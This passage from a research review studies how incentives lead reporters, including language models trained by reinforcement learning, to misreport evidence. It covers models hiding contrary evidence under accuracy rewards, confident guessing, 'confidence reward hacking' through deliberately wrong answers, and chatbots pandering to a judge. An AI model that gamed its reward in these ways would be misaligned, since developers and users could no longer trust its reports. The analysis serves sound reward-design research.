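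Outcome noise therefore matters in this theory only when it weakens the evidence and so pulls the reporter's estimates closer together. A forecaster with poor data on a volatile stock has estimates that barely move from the average, and even a small bias can be larger than those movements. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, shows that with squared losses, better evidence acts through the spread of the reporter's best estimates. He finds that the listener chooses more widely spread actions when the reporter is better informed, for a broad class of distributions that includes truncated bell curves. His reporter agrees with the listener about the average case but wants stronger reactions in both directions, so the result doesn't simply extend the pump example. Szalay says very little is known about how changes in the distribution of outcomes affect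 this kind of communication.

### When lying has a price

Cheap talk models have no penalty for false statements. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Reporters with low readings then inflate their claims by amounts the listener can work out, so the listener can recover the true readings. Reporters with high readings have too little room to exaggerate this way, so they all make the same top claims.

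Conscience or the risk of being caught may deter a reporter from lying. The strength of the second deterrent depends on how well the outcome exposes a lie. To illustrate, suppose there are two possible outcomes, the evaluator always sees which one occurs, and the evidence points to the right one with probability *a*. The reporter gains *g* by misreporting the evidence. It loses *L* whenever its report doesn't match the outcome, because the evaluator cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake.

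An honest report fails to match with probability 1 − *a*, and a false one with probability *a*. Lying therefore adds 2*a* − 1 to the chance of a mismatch, and it pays when

*g* > (2*a* − 1)*L*

If the evidence is right 95% of the time, the deterrent is 0.9*L*. At 60% it is 0.2*L*, and at 50% it is zero. Unpredictability from outcome noise now favors misreporting. For example, a stock analyst who flatters a company's managers to keep their goodwill runs less risk if the company's earnings are erratic.

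The evaluator could deter lying with a heavier penalty, but honest reporters would also incur it when their evidence is wrong. If the evidence is right 95% of the time, *L* must be at least 1.1*g* to deter lying, and an honest reporter loses about 0.06*g* per report on average. At 60%, *L* must be at least 5*g* and the honest reporter loses an average of 2*g*, more than a liar gains from the lie itself, so a reporter who could decline to answer might well do so.

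Judging a long record is fairer than judging single reports, but noise in the evidence weakens this method too. If a reporter lies in 10 of 100 reports and the evidence is right 95% of the time, the record would contain about 14 mismatches, compared with about 5 for an honest reporter. Luck would rarely produce that difference. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the dishonest reporter would have about 42 mismatches and the honest one about 40, which no evaluator could tell apart. A reporter who lied every time would still stand out at 60%, with about 60 mismatches.

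The base rate also affects the deterrent, because it helps determine how often the evidence turns out right. In the earlier example of the test for cracked bearings, a clean result is right 99% of the time, so the deterrent against inventing a fault is 0.98*L*. A flag is right only 30% of the time, which makes 2*a* − 1 negative, so a reporter expects a smaller penalty for hiding the flag than for reporting it. Even when a task is very predictable on average, then, the penalty may not deter a reporter with contrary evidence from hiding it.

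### Claims that nobody may check

If the evaluator sees the outcome only with probability *c*, the deterrent shrinks to *c*(2*a* − 1)*L*. Gentzkow and Shapiro study the effect of such checks when the penalty is a loss of reputation. In a simple version of their model, a news firm is either excellent, and so knows the truth and prints it, or ordinary, with evidence that is right 80% of the time. Readers think the two types are equally likely, and the firm wants them to think it is excellent.

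Suppose readers already give one account of an event a 60% chance of being true, and an ordinary firm's evidence points the other way. If readers trust the firm and never learn the truth, they put the probability that it is excellent at 0.52 after it prints the expected story and 0.48 after the unexpected one, so the firm gains by suppressing its evidence. If readers do learn the truth, that probability averages 0.15 after the expected story and 0.40 after the unexpected one. The firm therefore does better to print its evidence as long as readers learn the truth at least 14% of the time.

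With a prior of 75%, the required share rises to 60%. With a prior above 80%, no amount of checking is enough, for the same reason as in the crystal-ball game. These figures are illustrative, but they show that more frequent checking can offset a more skewed base rate, which makes the expected story more predictable, only up to a point.

Bias can be reduced without waiting for events to reveal the truth. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition between independently owned news outlets can also reduce bias, and their evidence from the news industry is consistent with this. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, an expert and a quack make claims to a judge who never sees the truth but has a rough private idea of it. The judge can reject any claim that is too far from that idea, and favors the more extreme claim if both pass. Without this tie-breaking rule, a speaker would gain by making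 more moderate claims, which are the most likely to pass. The paper applies the model to human raters who choose between answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the facts. The judge's own knowledge replaces a later check, but this works only because one of the speakers is known to be an expert and the judge follows the tie-breaking rule.

### Reports that decide whether anyone checks

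Sometimes the report determines whether anyone learns the outcome. If an analyst advises against funding a start-up and nobody funds it, nobody learns whether it would have made money. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, study experts with this kind of control, including film critics and the referees who advise journals on whether to publish a paper. An unpublished paper stays obscure, so nobody questions its referee's judgement.

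Suppose a film by an unknown director has a 40% chance of being good. A critic whose judgement is right 80% of the time sees it and likes it, which raises the chance to 73%. If she praises the film, people will go and find out whether it is good, and there is a 73% chance they will conclude that she was right. If she pans it and readers trust her, nobody goes, and readers are left believing there is an 86% chance that the film was bad and she was right. She therefore gains by panning a film she thinks is probably good.

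When audiences always learn the truth, this critic can be honest if the base rate of good films is anywhere from 20% to 80%. When a bad review keeps everyone away, so that no one can check it, the range shrinks to 50% to 80%. More generally, for an expert who is right with probability *t*, it shrinks from [1 − *t*, *t*] to [½, *t*]. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because experts cannot credibly recommend products that people already expect to be poor. A strong expectation that films are good does no more harm than before, but even a slight expectation that they are bad can prevent the critic from credibly reporting favorable evidence.

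An expert's good reputation can make her less believable, which Camara and Dupuis call the guru effect. Suppose enough people will see the film to settle its quality as long as they give it at least a 25% chance of being good. A bad review from the critic who is right 80% of the time lowers that chance from 40% to 14%, so people stay away and nobody finds out whether she was honest. Readers therefore cannot believe her. A critic who is right only 65% of the time can lower the chance only to 26%. People still go and can check her review, so she does better to be honest.

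Adding a second critic can make lying more or less risky. If one bad review would empty the cinema, a critic who pans a film she liked can expect her competitor to praise it and bring the audience back, which makes her lie riskier. But if it takes two bad reviews to empty the cinema, her competitor might pan the film too, giving her a chance to avoid being caught that she would not have alone.

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* shows that experts are more candid when their evidence is less noisy. In its model, the listener may learn the outcome only after following risky advice. The expert recommends the risky option if the evidence for it is strong enough. Better evidence and a higher base rate of success lower this threshold, while a stronger concern for reputation raises it. The paper proposes a bonus for risky advice that succeeds, which the listener can set to produce any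 desired rate of risk-taking.

Warnings can reverse the problem by letting false alarms go undetected. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) models an adviser whose warning leads a worker to take extra care. The project then succeeds whether or not the care was necessary, so its success doesn't show whether the warning was justified. Similarly, a factory that replaces every bearing reported as faulty and scraps the old one unopened would never catch a repair firm's model that invented faults. Opening a random sample of pumps, regardless of what the model reported, would expose both invented and hidden faults, but only as often as pumps are sampled and only as reliably as the model's evidence predicts what the mechanics find.

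## Theory: how the reward rule changes the effect

The reward formula that developers choose for reinforcement learning can change or remove the effect of predictability. Rewarding right answers gives the model an incentive to hide contrary evidence once the base rate is skewed enough, just as concern for reputation does. Rewarding accurate probabilities makes honesty the best policy at every base rate, although the model loses less reward by hiding evidence when the outcome is easy to guess. Rewards that depend on how other reporters do can push reports away from the common expectation instead of towards it.

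### Rewards for a right answer

An accuracy reward always makes the likelier outcome the best answer. Let *q* be the base rate of the common outcome and *L* the likelihood ratio of the contrary evidence. The reporter does best to name the rare outcome only if

*q*/(1 − *q*) < *L*

In the crystal-ball game, three in four balls with an orange core have an orange shell, compared with one in four balls with a blue core. An orange shell therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the limit on *q* is 3/4, the same limit as for a reporter who seeks a good reputation with a trusting evaluator.

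A grading program, however, gives the same reward for a match whether or not anyone trusts the model, so distrust cannot become self-fulfilling, as it can with a human evaluator.

When evidence varies in strength, a more skewed base rate keeps more of it from changing the best answer. If 5% of pumps have a cracked bearing, the prior odds against a crack are 19 to 1, so "fault" is the better answer only when the test result has a likelihood ratio above 19. If 1% of pumps have a cracked bearing, the ratio must be above 99.

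A developer could offset the base rate by giving more reward for correct reports of rare outcomes, for example 1 divided by the base rate of the outcome named. The expected reward for naming an outcome is then its posterior probability divided by its prior probability, which is highest for the outcome that the evidence favors. On a flagged pump, "fault" would earn 0.30/0.05, or about 5.9, on average, and "no fault" would earn 0.70/0.95, or about 0.7. The model would report its evidence at any base rate, but 70% of its "fault" answers would be wrong, and a reader who took them as conclusions would open many sound pumps.

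### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A model can also misreport by answering confidently when it has almost no evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of this habit to right-or-wrong grading. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Outcome noise lowers the guess's expected score but never below that of abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a graded rubric, which may still score "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts.

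They propose to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for a target of 0.75 and 9 points for a target of 0.9.

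Such a penalty can let a factory manager who knows the rule tell from the model's answer whether a pump was flagged. With a target of 0.75, the model does best to answer "I don't know" after a flag, when "no fault" has a 70% chance of being right. After a clean result that chance is 99%, so the model does best to answer "no fault". But the answer would still hide the flag if the base rate were skewed enough. If fewer than 4% of pumps had cracked bearings, "no fault" would meet the target even after a flag.

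### Rewards for an accurate probability

A developer can ask the model how probable a fault is instead of asking for a single answer. A *proper scoring rule* rewards stated probabilities so that the reporter's expected reward is highest when it states the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the reporter states a probability *r*, its penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the outcome occurs and *r*² if it does not.

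To see why honesty is optimal, suppose the reporter believes that the probability is *p*. Its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Both sides multiply out to *p* − 2*pr* + *r*². The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty that remains after the evidence, and the report doesn't affect it. The other term, (*r* − *p*)², is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Stating one's belief is therefore optimal at every base rate, and stating a probability that differs from it by *d* raises the expected loss by *d*², whatever the belief.

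The logarithmic score gives a reward of ln *r* if the outcome occurs and ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. Its expected value is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). The slope of this expression is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = *p*, where the expected reward is at its maximum. The curvature at that point is −1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], so a small error of *d* costs about

*d*²/[2*p*(1 − *p*)]

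For a belief of 50% this loss is 2*d*², and for a belief of 99% it is about 50*d*². The same error in the stated probability therefore reduces expected reward about 25 times as much when the outcome is nearly certain. "Predictable" here means nearly certain given the evidence, which can result from a skewed base rate or a lack of outcome noise.

A given piece of evidence moves the probability less when the outcome is nearly certain. If a reporter misstates its likelihood ratio by a small proportion *e*, the stated probability shifts by about *p*(1 − *p*)*e*. Substituting this for *d* gives an expected loss in score of *p*²(1 − *p*)²*e*² under the Brier score and *p*(1 − *p*)*e*²/2 under the logarithmic score. Both losses are largest at a belief of 50% and fall towards zero as the outcome becomes certain, so even the logarithmic score protects evidence least on highly predictable tasks.

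The next table shows how much reward a model loses if it hides a flag completely by stating the base rate, as if there had been no test. The flag always has a likelihood ratio of 8.

| Share of pumps with a crack | Chance of a crack after a flag | Brier cost of hiding the flag | Logarithmic cost of hiding the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.151 | 0.344 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.061 | 0.316 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.004 | 0.088 |

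Honesty has the higher expected reward in every row, but the difference can be very small. Suppose a model also receives an *approval reward*, which is based on how much an evaluator likes the report and is given before the outcome is known. Under the Brier score, a bonus of 0.01 for reassuring reports would make hiding the flag worthwhile when 1% of pumps are cracked, but not when 5% are. Under the logarithmic score, the same bonus would be too small in either case. One drawback of the logarithmic score is that a reporter receives an infinite penalty for stating a probability of zero for something that then happens.

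The margin also shrinks when only some reports can be checked. If the mechanics open a random share *c* of the pumps and the model receives no score on the others, an error of *d* reduces the expected reward by *cd*² under the Brier score. Honesty is still optimal as long as *c* is above zero and the report does not affect which pumps the mechanics open.

### Recovering the evidence from a stated probability

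Anyone who knows the base rate can recover the evidence behind a stated belief by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. The crystal ball example illustrates this with a reporter who sees an orange shell.

| | Six cores in ten are blue | Eight cores in ten are blue |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of an orange core | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Stated probability of an orange core | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| Posterior odds of an orange core | 2 | 3/4 |
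| Likelihood ratio of the orange shell | 3 | 3 |
| Best single answer | orange | blue |

The orange shell is equally strong evidence in both games. The stated probabilities preserve that evidence, but a single answer does so only when six in ten cores are blue.

This method requires the reader and the reporter to use the same base rate. If a model thinks that 10% of pumps are cracked and the manager divides out a base rate of 5%, the flag will appear to have a likelihood ratio of about 17 instead of 8. The model must also state its probabilities precisely. If one pump in 10,000 is cracked, a flag raises the probability of a crack from 0.01% to 0.08%, and a model that rounds to whole percentages will report zero with or without the flag. For such rare faults, asking directly for the test result would work better.

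### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Developers usually want a model to answer questions well in addition to knowing how reliable its answers are. Scoring its confidence alone could work against this. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and receive a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the problem by adding an accuracy reward. They call the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers to which it gives a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. The model gives an answer and its confidence *c* that the answer is right, and it receives

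*R* = *x* − (*c* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the proof for the Brier score shows that the best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model's expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true confidence in it. In one test by Damani and colleagues, RLCR reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy.

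On a flagged pump, "no fault" at 70% confidence earns 0.50 on average, while "fault" at 30% confidence earns 0.09, so the base rate still determines the answer, as it does under a plain accuracy reward. But the model would state 99% confidence after a clean result, so the manager can tell from the confidence whether the pump was flagged.

If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily against the reward for correctness, a model can earn more from a deliberately wrong answer than from an honest one. With a penalty weight of *k*, an honest answer that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. With a weight of 2, an honest answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues,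 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and shows that the weight must be at most 1 to rule it out.

However small its weight, the logarithmic score can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than the model's best answer. With a weight of 1, this happens whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A smaller weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero. Damani and colleagues derive the general condition for avoiding the problem. At any given confidence *c*, the confidence penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being right. Under the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2*c*, which is never above 1. Under the logarithmic score it is ln[(1 − *c*)/*c*], which grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. A reward that breaks this condition encourages deliberately wrong answers on tasks that are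 unpredictable in the sense of noisy, because even the best answer to those tasks will probably be wrong.

RLCR's reward is an average of scores under the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Tan and colleagues prove that such averaging over many targets yields a reward under which both accuracy and calibration are optimal. To get RLCR, suppose an exam draws its target *t* at random, with density 2(1 − *t*), and counts the model's answer only if *c* is above *t*. On average, a right answer then earns the integral of 2(1 − *t*) from 0 to *c*, which is 1 − (1 − *c*)². A wrong answer loses the integral of 2*t* over the same range, which is *c*². These are the RLCR rewards, so a model under RLCR has the same incentives as one that takes Kalai and colleagues' exam without knowing the target.

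A single confidence is enough to recover the evidence on a yes-or-no question, but not when there are many possible answers. A patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor who reads "appendicitis, 60%" does not learn about the kidney stone. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to this case by asking the model for several answers, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities.

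### Contests with other forecasters

So far, each reward has depended only on one reporter's report and the outcome. In a winner-take-all contest, the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the outcome, and those who tie share it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when many forecasters compete this way, each has an incentive to exaggerate.

Take again the forecaster whose evidence points to growth of 6% when everyone expected 2%, and whose honest estimate is 4%. Raising her forecast slightly above 4% hardly reduces her chance of being right, because her beliefs peak at 4% and are almost flat there. But her rivals' forecasts cluster around 2%, so the further she moves from 2%, the fewer people she would have to share the prize with. In equilibrium, every forecaster gives private evidence a weight of

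*C* = [√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*]/(2*ν*)

where *τ* is the precision of the evidence and *ν* is the precision of the common expectation (precision is 1 divided by the variance). If the two are equally precise, *C* is 0.62 and she forecasts about 4.5%. If her reward depended only on the distance between her forecast and the outcome, under a rule that the evaluator had fixed in advance, she would do best to report 4%. The forecaster who wants a reputation, and whose evaluator takes her forecasts at face value, reports 3%.

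| Precision of the common expectation compared with the evidence | Weight on evidence under a fixed accuracy rule | Weight when seeking a reputation | Weight in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Nine times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A tighter common expectation, which is one sense of predictability, makes both distortions larger relative to the honest weight, but in opposite directions. With no common expectation, both would disappear. The contest does less harm than reputational rewards to a reader who understands the incentive, because she can work backwards from an exaggerated forecast to the exact evidence. In the reputation theory, shading becomes vagueness once the evaluator understands it, so the exact evidence is lost.

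A contest can also make it worthwhile to report contrary evidence on questions with two outcomes. Suppose many reporters have independent evidence about whether the same hidden core is blue or orange, each piece of evidence is right three times in four, and everyone who names the right color shares a prize. If all the others said "blue", a reporter who said "orange" would win the whole prize whenever the core was orange. When the base rate of blue, *q*, is above 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which reporters with orange evidence report it with probability 4(1 − *q*), which makes the expected reward for both answers the same for them. They report it 80% of the time at a base rate of 0.8 and 40% of the time at 0.9. Under an accuracy reward, they would do best never to report it at either base rate.

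Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that competition alone does not produce these effects when reporters have independent evidence and their rewards average over the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a reporter in the crystal-ball game has such a rival, and its reward is the evaluator's assessment of how well informed it is minus the same assessment of the rival. The reporter cannot change the rival's expected assessment, which is 1/2 whatever the color of the core. When eight cores in ten are blue and the reporter sees an orange shell, calling it blue earns 0.38 − 0.50 and calling it orange earns 0.29 − 0.50. The false report is better by 0.09, the same as without a rival. Subtracting a group's average score, as a common version of reinforcement learning does, is also harmless because it does not change which answer scores best.

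### A judge who picks one of two chatbots

Comparison can also favor honesty. In the game from *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge tries to pick the informed one of two chatbots. Both chatbots know which of them has seen the facts, and each is rewarded if the judge picks it. The true answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has a private hint that lies within a known distance of the truth, say 0.5, so a claim is plausible to her if it is within 0.5 of her hint.

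In the judge's best equilibrium, the informed chatbot reports the truth and the uninformed one picks a number at random from the whole range. If only one claim is plausible, the judge knows which chatbot to choose. If both are plausible, she has no reason to prefer either, because the false claims follow the same distribution as the true ones. Whether the equilibrium holds depends on how she breaks these ties.

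If she tossed a coin, the uninformed chatbot would always make moderate claims instead of choosing at random, because from its point of view a claim of 0 has a 50% chance of being plausible and a claim of 1 has only a 25% chance. To remove this incentive, she must favor the more extreme claim often enough that the uninformed chatbot wins with 83% of its plausible claims of 1 but only 42% of its plausible claims of 0. Either claim then gives it a 21% chance of winning overall.

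The informed chatbot faces a rival whose claims have the same distribution as the truth, so no claim has an advantage in itself. But the truth is always plausible to the judge, while a false claim may not be, so the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth. The judge picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time, and no other procedure, including a longer debate, would let her do better.

The tie-breaking rule never requires the judge to pick an answer she finds less credible. But she has no reason to follow it either, and real raters may well choose at random or prefer the safer answer. A reward equal to the judge's belief that a chatbot is informed would have the same effect as breaking ties at random, because two plausible claims would earn the same reward.

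When moderate truths are much more common than extreme ones, the uninformed chatbot *panders*, meaning it favors answers the judge is likely to find plausible. An extreme claim would match the judge's hint so rarely that even winning every tie would not make up for it. The chatbot therefore avoids extreme claims and imitates the distribution of true answers within a narrower central range. The informed chatbot still tells the truth, and if it makes a claim outside that range, the judge knows it is the informed one. An uneven prior, which is one form of predictability, therefore distorts only the uninformed chatbot's answers.

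A good reputation can cause pandering even if every answer is equally likely. If the judge starts out twice as confident in one chatbot as in the other, the more trusted chatbot keeps its claims between −0.5 and 0.5 when it is the one without evidence, while the less trusted chatbot would use the whole range.

Under this result, the informed chatbot can truthfully report even imperfect evidence if its rival has seen only a degraded version of the same evidence. The proof no longer works if the two have independent evidence, such as separate tests of the same pump, because each then has information about the truth that the other lacks.

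## Laboratory experiments with people

People respond to the incentives described in the theories, but much less sharply than predicted. When Meloso and colleagues raised the base rate of the common outcome from 60% to 80%, the share of reporters' plans that involved misreporting rose from 51% to 63%. In theory, it could have risen from 0% to 100%. Experiments on partisan reporters add evidence about outcome noise and the risk of exposure. In these experiments, people also reveal more than they credibly can under the theory of cheap talk.

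### The crystal-ball experiment

Meloso and colleagues ran the crystal-ball game with 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. Half acted as reporters and half as evaluators for all 64 rounds of a session. In every round, the software paired each reporter with a random evaluator. The base rate of blue cores switched between 60% and 80% after every 16 rounds. Half of the sessions started at 60% and half at 80%, to keep practice from distorting the comparison between the two rates.

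Before seeing the shell, reporters chose either to report its color truthfully or to say "blue" whatever its color. They could therefore misreport contrary evidence (an orange shell) but not a blue shell. They earned one euro cent for each percentage point of the evaluator's assessment (the stated chance that the ball came from the informative urn).

In theory, a reporter with a trusting evaluator does best to tell the truth when the base rate is below 75% and to misreport when it is above 75%. The two base rates, 60% and 80%, fall on either side of this limit.

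Meloso and colleagues focused on the second block of rounds at each base rate, when participants already knew the game. Reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time at a base rate of 60% and 37% of the time at 80%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the first blocks, they chose it 53% and 44% of the time, respectively. Practice made reporters clearly less truthful at 80%, but the smaller drop at 60% could be due to chance.

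The size of the rewards helps to explain these choices. Given the assessments evaluators actually made, a reporter with an orange shell at a base rate of 80% earned an average of 45 cents by calling it blue and 35 cents by telling the truth. At 60%, the averages were 42 cents for the false report and 44 cents for the truth, and reporters split almost evenly between the two.

Reporters differed widely, which the averages don't show. About 41% mostly misreported at both base rates, and 30% were mostly truthful at both. Only 15% switched as the theory predicts, from mostly truthful at 60% to mostly misreporting at 80%. The rest fit none of these patterns. The switchers could account for most of the 12-point difference.

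### Evaluators who mistook accuracy for honesty

Evaluators cared more about accuracy at the higher base rate, although they should have cared less because fewer reporters were truthful there. The table compares their average assessments with those that Bayes' rule gives for the reporters' actual behavior.

| Assessment of a blue report | Base rate 60% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Core is blue: evaluators' average | 54% | 56% |
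| Core is blue: justified by reporters' behavior | 57% | 55% |
| Core is orange: evaluators' average | 35% | 30% |
| Core is orange: justified by reporters' behavior | 40% | 44% |

The evaluators' largest error was to punish wrong blue reports too harshly at a base rate of 80%. They seem to have treated accuracy as a sign of honesty. When eight cores in ten are blue, a blue report usually matches the core even if the reporter saw an orange shell. Blue reports were right 82% of the time at this base rate, compared with 66% at the lower one, so an evaluator who took each match as proof of truthfulness would trust reporters more at the higher base rate, even though they deserved less trust there. Meloso and colleagues reproduced the pattern by simulating evaluators who learn in this mistaken way. Simulated evaluators who learned correctly from the same experience did not show it.

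Poor arithmetic was not the main cause. Most evaluators judged orange reports, which nobody could fake, almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Some of these same people produced the overreaction at 80%.

The error made honesty more attractive. If evaluators had judged their behavior correctly at a base rate of 80%, reporters would have gained about 22 cents by calling an orange shell blue, instead of 10. Meloso and colleagues suggest that clients could get better advice by making experts' past accuracy more prominent, partly because doing so may encourage the same error.

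### Programs as evaluators

A reporter who faces a human evaluator has to guess how much that person trusts her. To remove some of this uncertainty, Meloso and colleagues recruited new participants, made all of them reporters, and used programs as evaluators. One program treated every report as truthful. Another started by treating every possible share of truthful reporters as equally likely, then updated after each encounter. A third started the same way but never updated.

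The next table leaves out the learning program, whose assessments changed as it learned. The gains for the other two programs follow from the rules that Meloso and colleagues gave them.

| Evaluator | Base rate | Average gain from telling the truth about an orange shell | Truthful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting program | 60% | 22 cents | 66% |
| Human | 60% | 2 cents | 49% |
| Open-minded program that never learns | 60% | 1 cent | 45% |
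| Trusting program | 80% | −10 cents | 34% |
| Human | 80% | −10 cents | 37% |
| Open-minded program that never learns | 80% | −20 cents | 35% |

The trusting program raised truthfulness by 17 points at a base rate of 60%, where reporters gain a lot from telling the truth if the evaluator trusts them. It had no significant effect at 80%, where reporters gain from misreporting even with a trusting evaluator. At both base rates, reporters who faced the learning program behaved like those who faced people. At 60%, the learning program could have learned to trust reporters, which would have strengthened their incentive to tell the truth. But they misreported in 46% of the early rounds, so the program's estimate of their truthfulness hardly improved.

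The trusting program most closely resembles a grading program in reinforcement learning, because its payments amount to an accuracy reward. Under this reward, truthfulness fell by 32 points between the two base rates, nearly three times the drop with human evaluators. Human evaluators may therefore have masked much of the effect that a skewed base rate has under a fixed rule.

The reporters who were truthful at both base rates may dislike lying, as Meloso and colleagues suggest, but they may also have been confused or acting out of habit. With the trusting program, about a third of plans were the less rewarding one at each base rate. At 60% the less rewarding plan was to misreport, which a dislike of lying can't explain. Confusion or habit could produce a similar share of truthful plans at 80%, where truthful reporting was less rewarding.

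### What two base rates can show

The experiment gives good evidence that a more skewed base rate can cause more misreporting, because the same people played at both base rates, the order varied, and the strength of the evidence stayed the same. But it used only two base rates, so the results fit both a sudden drop in truthfulness at 75%, as the theory predicts, and a smooth decline from 50% upwards. Testing the threshold would require base rates just below and just above 75%.

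The level of misreporting is harder to interpret than the change in it. A reporter who chose plans by tossing a coin would be truthful half the time, which is almost exactly the rate observed when the base rate was 60%. Reporters could not call a blue shell orange, so the experiment could not measure how often they would make unprofitable errors, for comparison with the profitable ones. It also could not detect reporters who would exaggerate contrary evidence.

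Requiring reporters to commit to a plan in advance may also have lowered truthfulness. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, tried both methods in a different game and found that people who chose their messages in advance were much less truthful than people who saw their evidence first. They misreported more even when they had nothing to gain by it. Since reporters in the crystal-ball game planned ahead at both base rates, any such effect would change the figures of 49% and 37% more than the difference between them.

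The practical lesson depends on whether one counts all reports or only those that follow contrary evidence. Todesco, in *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, quotes Ottaviani's advice that firms should trust experts when the outcome is more uncertain, because advice about a fairly certain outcome is less trustworthy. But contrary evidence is rarer when the base rate is more skewed. An orange shell comes up in 45% of draws at a base rate of 60% and in 35% at 80%. Multiplying these figures by the shares of plans that misreport an orange shell gives a false report in 23% of rounds at 60% and 22% at 80%. The evaluator therefore heard false reports about equally often at both base rates, but learned of only 37% of the orange shells at 80%, compared with 49% at 60%. A developer who measured a model's honesty by the share of all its reports that were false could miss that the model misreported contrary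 evidence more often when it occurred.

### Reporters with a stake in the decision

In partisan cheap talk, conflict between the two sides limits what a reporter can credibly say. Cai and Wang (2003) tested this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The reporter saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it. The listener then chose an action from 1 to 9. Listeners earned most if the action equaled the number, while reporters earned most if the action exceeded the number by a known bias. No two people were paired more than once, so reporters could not build a reputation with a particular listener.

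The table shows how closely messages and actions followed the true number, and how closely they would follow it in the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's theory. A correlation of 1 means they followed the number perfectly, and 0 means they carried no information about it.

| Bias | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: actual | Number and action: predicted | Number and action: actual |
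|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at every bias except the smallest they were more informative than the theory allows. At a bias of 4, the theory predicts that listeners will ignore every message. More than half of all messages were "9", but the true number averaged 6.0 after a "9" and 2.9 after a "1". Listeners trusted the messages more than they deserved, choosing 6.6 on average after a "9". This excess trust helped reporters, who earned 37 points per round instead of the predicted 29, and hurt listeners, who earned 66 instead of 72. In a session of 31 rounds at this bias, neither side's earnings moved steadily towards the predicted level.

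In the theory, a larger bias has the same effect on what reporters can say as a narrower spread of numbers. Cai and Wang's results therefore indirectly support the prediction that partisan reporters pass on less when outcomes are easier to guess, although the experiment did not vary the spread itself.

Other experiments have produced the same excess of information. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, call it a persistent theme of games with one reporter and one listener. The extra information does not always help the listener. In a market experiment they describe, sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not. Letting sellers talk led to more trade, but mainly because gullible buyers paid more than the assets were worth.

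In the crystal-ball game, reporters were truthful only half the time at a base rate where complete honesty was possible. At a base rate of 80%, 37% of plans were truthful, although the theory predicts none. Cai and Wang found a similar pattern, with messages conveying less than full information at the smallest bias and more than predicted at larger ones. In both experiments people reacted in the predicted direction, but their behavior was less extreme than the theory predicts. An observed effect of predictability is therefore likely to be smaller than the theoretical one.

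People sometimes communicate much less than their shared interests would allow. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) studied games in which the two sides' interests sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted, and found that some reporters deceived the listener even when their interests agreed. The researchers attribute this to some reporters not wanting the listener to earn more than them. Such envy probably does not explain the misreporting in the crystal-ball game, since reporters there behaved no differently when the evaluator was a learning program.

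### Limited reasoning and aversion to lying

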